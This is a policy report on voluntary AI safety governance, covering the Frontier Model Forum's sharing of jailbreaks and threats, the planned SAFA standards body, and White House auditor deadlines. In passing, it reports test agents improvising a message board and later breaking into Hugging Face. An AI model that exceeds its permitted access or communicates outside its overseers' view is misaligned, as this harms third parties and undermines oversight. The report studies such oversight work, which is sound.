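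Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan had failed by 1996. Customers gained nothing from the escrow and could buy products without it. Weight escrow is more likely to attract users when its purpose is continuity of service, because customers have a reason to ask for it and may choose a supplier that offers it. Escrow for outside approval looks more like Clipper, since the developer carries the burden and the public gets most of the benefit. It would probably need a law or an agreement among all the leading developers.

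In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published a widely read critique of the schemes that followed Clipper. They objected especially to governments' demands for access to enormous numbers of keys within hours and without users' knowledge. Weight escrow might involve only a few dozen files, the custodians could take weeks over a release, and the developer would know about it. These differences answer much of the 1997 criticism, but not the concern about concentrated value. A stolen Clipper key exposed the calls of one device, whereas the key to a frontier model could expose something worth billions of dollars. A developer could limit the damage from early mistakes by starting with a retired model that has no dangerous abilities.

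## Where the existing AI industry forums fall short

Six companies already exchange secrets through the Frontier Model Forum, but these are less valuable than model weights, which no frontier developer has put in escrow. Three of the six now plan a second body to set standards, and four have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

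Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for chambers of commerce and trade associations, which exist to serve their members' common interests. Unlike most trade associations, it has a policy against lobbying. According to the Forum, its executive director, Chris Meserole, leads the work, and representatives of the member companies make up the operating board. Members' fees fund the Forum.

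When the founders announced the Forum in July 2023, they said it would set up an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy. The Forum's description of its governance doesn't mention one, and there is no public sign that it was ever created. An advisory board couldn't have overruled the members, but it would have let some outsiders see the work regularly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for companies that want to join. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of taking safety seriously, which includes publishing its guidelines for managing risks and having reviews that can delay a launch. It must also agree to take part and contribute money for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for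 at least 12 months, so a developer six months behind the leaders could qualify.

The Forum's membership criteria don't test whether a company can protect the other members' secrets. That omission is strange by the standards of a clearinghouse, which first checks whether a new member can pay. The Forum's sharing agreement may contain security requirements, but the Forum hasn't published it.

### What members may share, and for what purposes

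The Forum began by passing on advance notice. When Anthropic was about to publish several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped it to alert researchers at the other companies. Experts and lawyers from the members then spent about a year on a formal agreement, which all of them signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary, narrow and open only to members. It covers three categories of information:

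| Category | What it includes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety or security | A prompt that gets past the safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Signs that identify a group of attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A model's skill at designing biological weapons |

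The agreement also limits what recipients may do. If Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak, Google may use it for nine purposes, which appear in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a policy brief from May 2026:

- detecting threats
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- improving safeguards
- looking for the same weakness in its own systems
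- evaluating its models
- preparing its response to incidents
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- developing safer models, for example by generating training data that fills a known gap

This list is sensible and rules out the most obvious abuse, in which Google's sales team tells customers about Anthropic's weakness. The last purpose is the hardest to police. If Google trains a model on examples based on Anthropic's jailbreak, the model may also get better at telling a chemistry student from a poisoner. It would then refuse fewer legitimate questions and be a better product, and Google couldn't separate that benefit from the safety improvement.

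### Results without numbers

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May, it said the information sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". In June, Chris Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

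These claims are believable, but outsiders can't tell how significant they are. Neither the February update nor the May brief gives how many items members shared, how often a member refused to share, or any outside check on the results. The Forum could truthfully report success if six companies each contributed ten items in a year, but also if one contributed 55 and the other five contributed one each, which would be serious free riding.

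NASA publishes monthly totals of the reports it receives from pilots without identifying any pilot. The Forum has to be more careful, because with only six members even a total can reveal something about one of them. But it could publish yearly figures for each category, the number of members that contributed at least five items, and the typical time between a warning and a repair. An auditor could check these figures against the Forum's records without publishing the details.

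Near misses don't fit easily into the agreement. The Forum argues in its May brief that voluntary channels are generally better than formal reports for near misses and early warning signs, but none of the agreement's three categories is about them. When OpenAI's staff saw test agents using an improvised message board that month, OpenAI could perhaps have reported this as a capability of concern, since the Forum gives model autonomy as an example. It is less clear which category would have covered OpenAI's decision in June to let the test continue, a human misjudgement that other companies could have learned from.

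No public account mentions a warning through the Forum before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face isn't a member, so it wouldn't have received one anyway. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as future work.

### Sharing information about copycats

Three members have used the Forum for something much closer to their commercial interests. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited people familiar with the matter who said the companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make a cheaper version of a large one. It becomes adversarial when a competitor breaks the terms of service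 to collect answers in bulk and copy abilities it would otherwise have to develop itself.

A shared channel helps here because a copier can move from one company to the next. Suppose each of the three developers recognises a copier only after it has collected 100,000 answers. A copier that goes to each in turn gets 300,000. If the first developer shares what gave the copier away, such as payment details or a pattern in its questions, the other two can block it almost immediately, and it gets little more than 100,000.

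US authorities estimate that this copying costs US AI developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. That estimate must depend heavily on how many users of a cheap copy would have paid for the original.

There is also a safety argument against copying. Meserole told Congress that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it with nobody to stop them. This real danger makes copying a reasonable subject for a safety forum, but the companies would have wanted to stop it even if it were safe.

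The sharing inequality from the start of the report, b > p·L + q·R, suggests why companies would cooperate more on this subject than on most. The benefit b is large because each company protects its own revenue. The loss L from a leak is small because the company is reporting someone else's misconduct. By contrast, a company that reports a near miss gains almost nothing and admits its own failure.

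Members may therefore share most when doing so protects their income, but the evidence for this is weak. It consists mainly of one news story with anonymous sources, and the Forum's own updates describe plenty of sharing about jailbreaks, which can embarrass the company whose model is vulnerable. The numbers missing from those updates would help settle the question, and it would be even more useful to know whether any member has ever told the others about a serious failure that no outsider could have discovered.

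Legal risk is the exception to this favourable balance, because three leading companies are helping one another shut out competitors. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. Mistakes would also spread if developers copied one another's bans. A company that sends a million questions to test a model's accuracy may look as if it is copying the model, and if one developer bans it and the others follow, it loses access to all three. The Forum could reduce this danger by passing on the evidence and letting each developer decide about its own customers.

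### Five questions for the Forum

The five questions that a developer should ask any intermediary get mixed answers from the Forum:

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does it gain from misusing secrets? | It sells no models, but the six members supply its money and its board |
| What may it and the recipients do, and at what penalty? | Members may use information for nine purposes; the Forum has published no penalties |
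| Who can force it to disclose? | Courts can demand its records, as they can from other private bodies |
| How much must it see? | Only three categories, though it isn't clear how much of the material its own staff read |
| Who can check that it kept its word? | Its members, through the board; it has announced no outside auditor |

These answers may be good enough for a large member, which has a seat on the board, knows the other five companies, and can stop sharing whenever it likes. A small developer that joined later would have less reason for confidence, because it couldn't easily find out whether the founders had followed the rules before then, and the public has the least information of all.

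The Forum has a good argument for its narrow scope. It says precise categories let it bring together the engineers who can fix a problem, whereas a vague mandate would give them too many reports of little value. It also thinks companies are more likely to keep taking part when they know exactly what they have agreed to. This is probably right, and six competitors did sign. But the narrow scope doesn't explain why the Forum publishes no totals, which would be easier to compile for three categories than for thirty.

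Its other main argument is that governments shouldn't mix voluntary sharing with compulsory reporting. If joining a forum exposes companies to regulatory duties, the Forum warns, they "will rationally limit what they share". NASA's experience with pilots supports this. The Forum doesn't reject compulsory reporting, but it asks for precise definitions of an incident and deadlines that give companies time to investigate a failure before they have to explain it.

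Reporting to the Forum needs to be clearly separate from reporting to the government. A company might tell the Forum about a serious incident and feel it had done its duty. A law could prevent this by stating that a report to the Forum neither creates nor satisfies an obligation to tell the government. The Forum could also follow the example of the nuclear operators' institute and alert the regulator when a member fails to do so.

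Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, which he said would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch". The Forum has an interest in that advice. Three months later, news broke that three of the Forum's four founders were planning a new institution.

### The plan for a standards authority

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Like Thomas, he modelled it on FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

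The White House considered a similar idea, but it stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The three companies were already in talks, which had begun before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay appeared.

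By late September the plan was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and it included no role for a government supervisor. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December there was no public sign of a launch.

According to 李, the working group wants SAFA to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. The reporting rules overlap with SAFE, the incident exchange that another group of companies drafted in August, so a developer could end up with two sets of rules for the same incident.

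The group hasn't decided whether SAFA should also test models. Some members doubt that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has enough resources and want to add tests of their own. That would make SAFA responsible for both standards and testing, which the Council on Foreign Relations advises separating.

The list of possible scientific advisers shows how few people are both expert and independent. It includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on its lists, so it is possible that neither is involved. Both know the subject extremely well, but METR would be an obvious applicant for certification as an auditor, so Barnes would have to stay out of writing the criteria. Christiano would have a similar conflict of interest with any rule that affected OpenAI.

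### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

The companies that FINRA regulates also pay for it, so in that respect SAFA would resemble it closely. The difference lies in the law behind it:

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join | Terms undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Access to records | It can demand documents and testimony from members | Members would have to agree to it |
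| Penalties | It can fine a firm, suspend it or bar it from the business | Not set out |
| Public supervisor | The SEC reviews its rules and penalties and can remove its directors | None |

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nothing has been said about the enforcement powers of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Those powers matter most when compliance is expensive. A developer that expects to earn $10 billion a year from a new model would lose about $820 million if SAFA told it to wait 30 days and repair a flaw. Leaving SAFA might cost it $300 million a year in business from nervous customers, so it would have a strong financial reason to leave. If US law required membership and half the developer's customers were American, leaving would cost $5 billion a year, and the developer would wait.

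SAFA could create some of these powers by contract. Its founders could each deposit a bond, open their records to inspectors and promise a year's notice before leaving. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can agree to change it when it becomes inconvenient. Stockbrokers would find this much harder because the SEC must approve changes to their industry's rules.

Government supervision also helps a private regulator defend itself against antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, and noted that the SEC had no power to review what the exchange had done. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions,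 because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision and the SEC had used its powers. If SAFA refused to certify an auditor, or declared a competitor's model unsafe, its position would be closer to the exchange's in *Silver*. It should therefore at least give reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the founding companies.

FINRA can miss fraud despite its powers. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports concern that the public members of FINRA's board may acquire conflicts of interest over time. The Council compares industry funding for an AI evaluator to banks paying the agencies that rated their mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep their money entirely out of writing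 the standards.

### The case for going ahead without the government

The best argument for SAFA is that nothing better will be available soon. Congress hasn't created a regulator, the White House dropped its own plan, and developers keep releasing models. A common standard for testing or incident reports would be useful even if nobody could enforce it, because customers and insurers could use it to compare companies. Hassabis expects that industry would have to provide most of the money for testing, since the work needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

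Developers might reasonably fear that a government regulator would use their secrets or their launch dates for political purposes. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) points to a Supreme Court decision in June that put almost every federal agency under the president's control. A regulator that could block a model would then answer to a president who could dismiss its head at will.

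Gadinis prefers the accounting model. Professional bodies set up an international committee to write accounting standards in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

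This seems a more realistic model for SAFA than FINRA, because a government can refuse to recognise a private standard without running the body that writes it. But it also weakens the case for leaving the industry alone. The club took 28 years to become independent, and did so because a powerful regulator had something it wanted. SAFA would need similar pressure, perhaps from government departments that refused to rely on its certificates when buying models until its board was independent.

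### Who gets shut out

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he says the dispute is over who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

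Cohere competes with all three founders, but the concern is reasonable. If certifying a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. Some rules could also exclude open-weight developers without mentioning them. For example, these developers couldn't meet a sensible-sounding requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

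According to 李, the working group doesn't expect SAFA's first evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers. Those left out would save the cost at first, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. By then the founders would have written the standards and decided what counts as a frontier model. Something similar may have happened in government. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing models.

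The founders could answer much of this criticism before the launch by publishing drafts for comment, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and reserving seats for smaller and open-weight developers. They could also write rules about results and let each developer choose its method. One such rule could require evidence that a model gives little help with biological weapons even after someone has removed its safeguards. A closed developer might find that test harder to pass than an open-weight developer that had left the dangerous material out of its training data.

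### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, while SAFA was still a plan, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump, accepting a deadline for hiring the kind of auditors that SAFA would certify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

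The accord came without dates. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to have an independent committee of the board check compliance |

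According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should, among other things, "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a good place to start, given the break-in at Hugging Face.

The AI companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards those auditors will check. Each company also writes its own standards, so it could pass its audit by setting undemanding ones and following them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments with deadlines requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

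Each company can also choose its own auditor. Suppose a developer's controls are so weak that 80% of competent auditors would fail them. If one auditor is assigned at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If it can privately consult four auditors first, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Certification would help by removing incompetent auditors, but honest auditors can disagree when the methods are new, so the developer could still look for one who would pass it. SAFA, or any other certifying body, would do more good by assigning the auditors itself.

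It will be too late to do this for the first round, but the companies could still commit in each contract to replace an auditor who later fails to get certified. They could also let the auditor report directly to the independent board committee, so that the managers responsible for a failure can't edit the account of it.

Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but haven't signed the accord, while Nvidia and SpaceX have signed it but aren't members of the Forum. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw at SpaceX therefore can't assume the Forum's agreement lets Anthropic hear about it. The audit contract would need to specify who may receive such a warning, and the audited company would have to agree to those terms before anyone knew what the warning would be.
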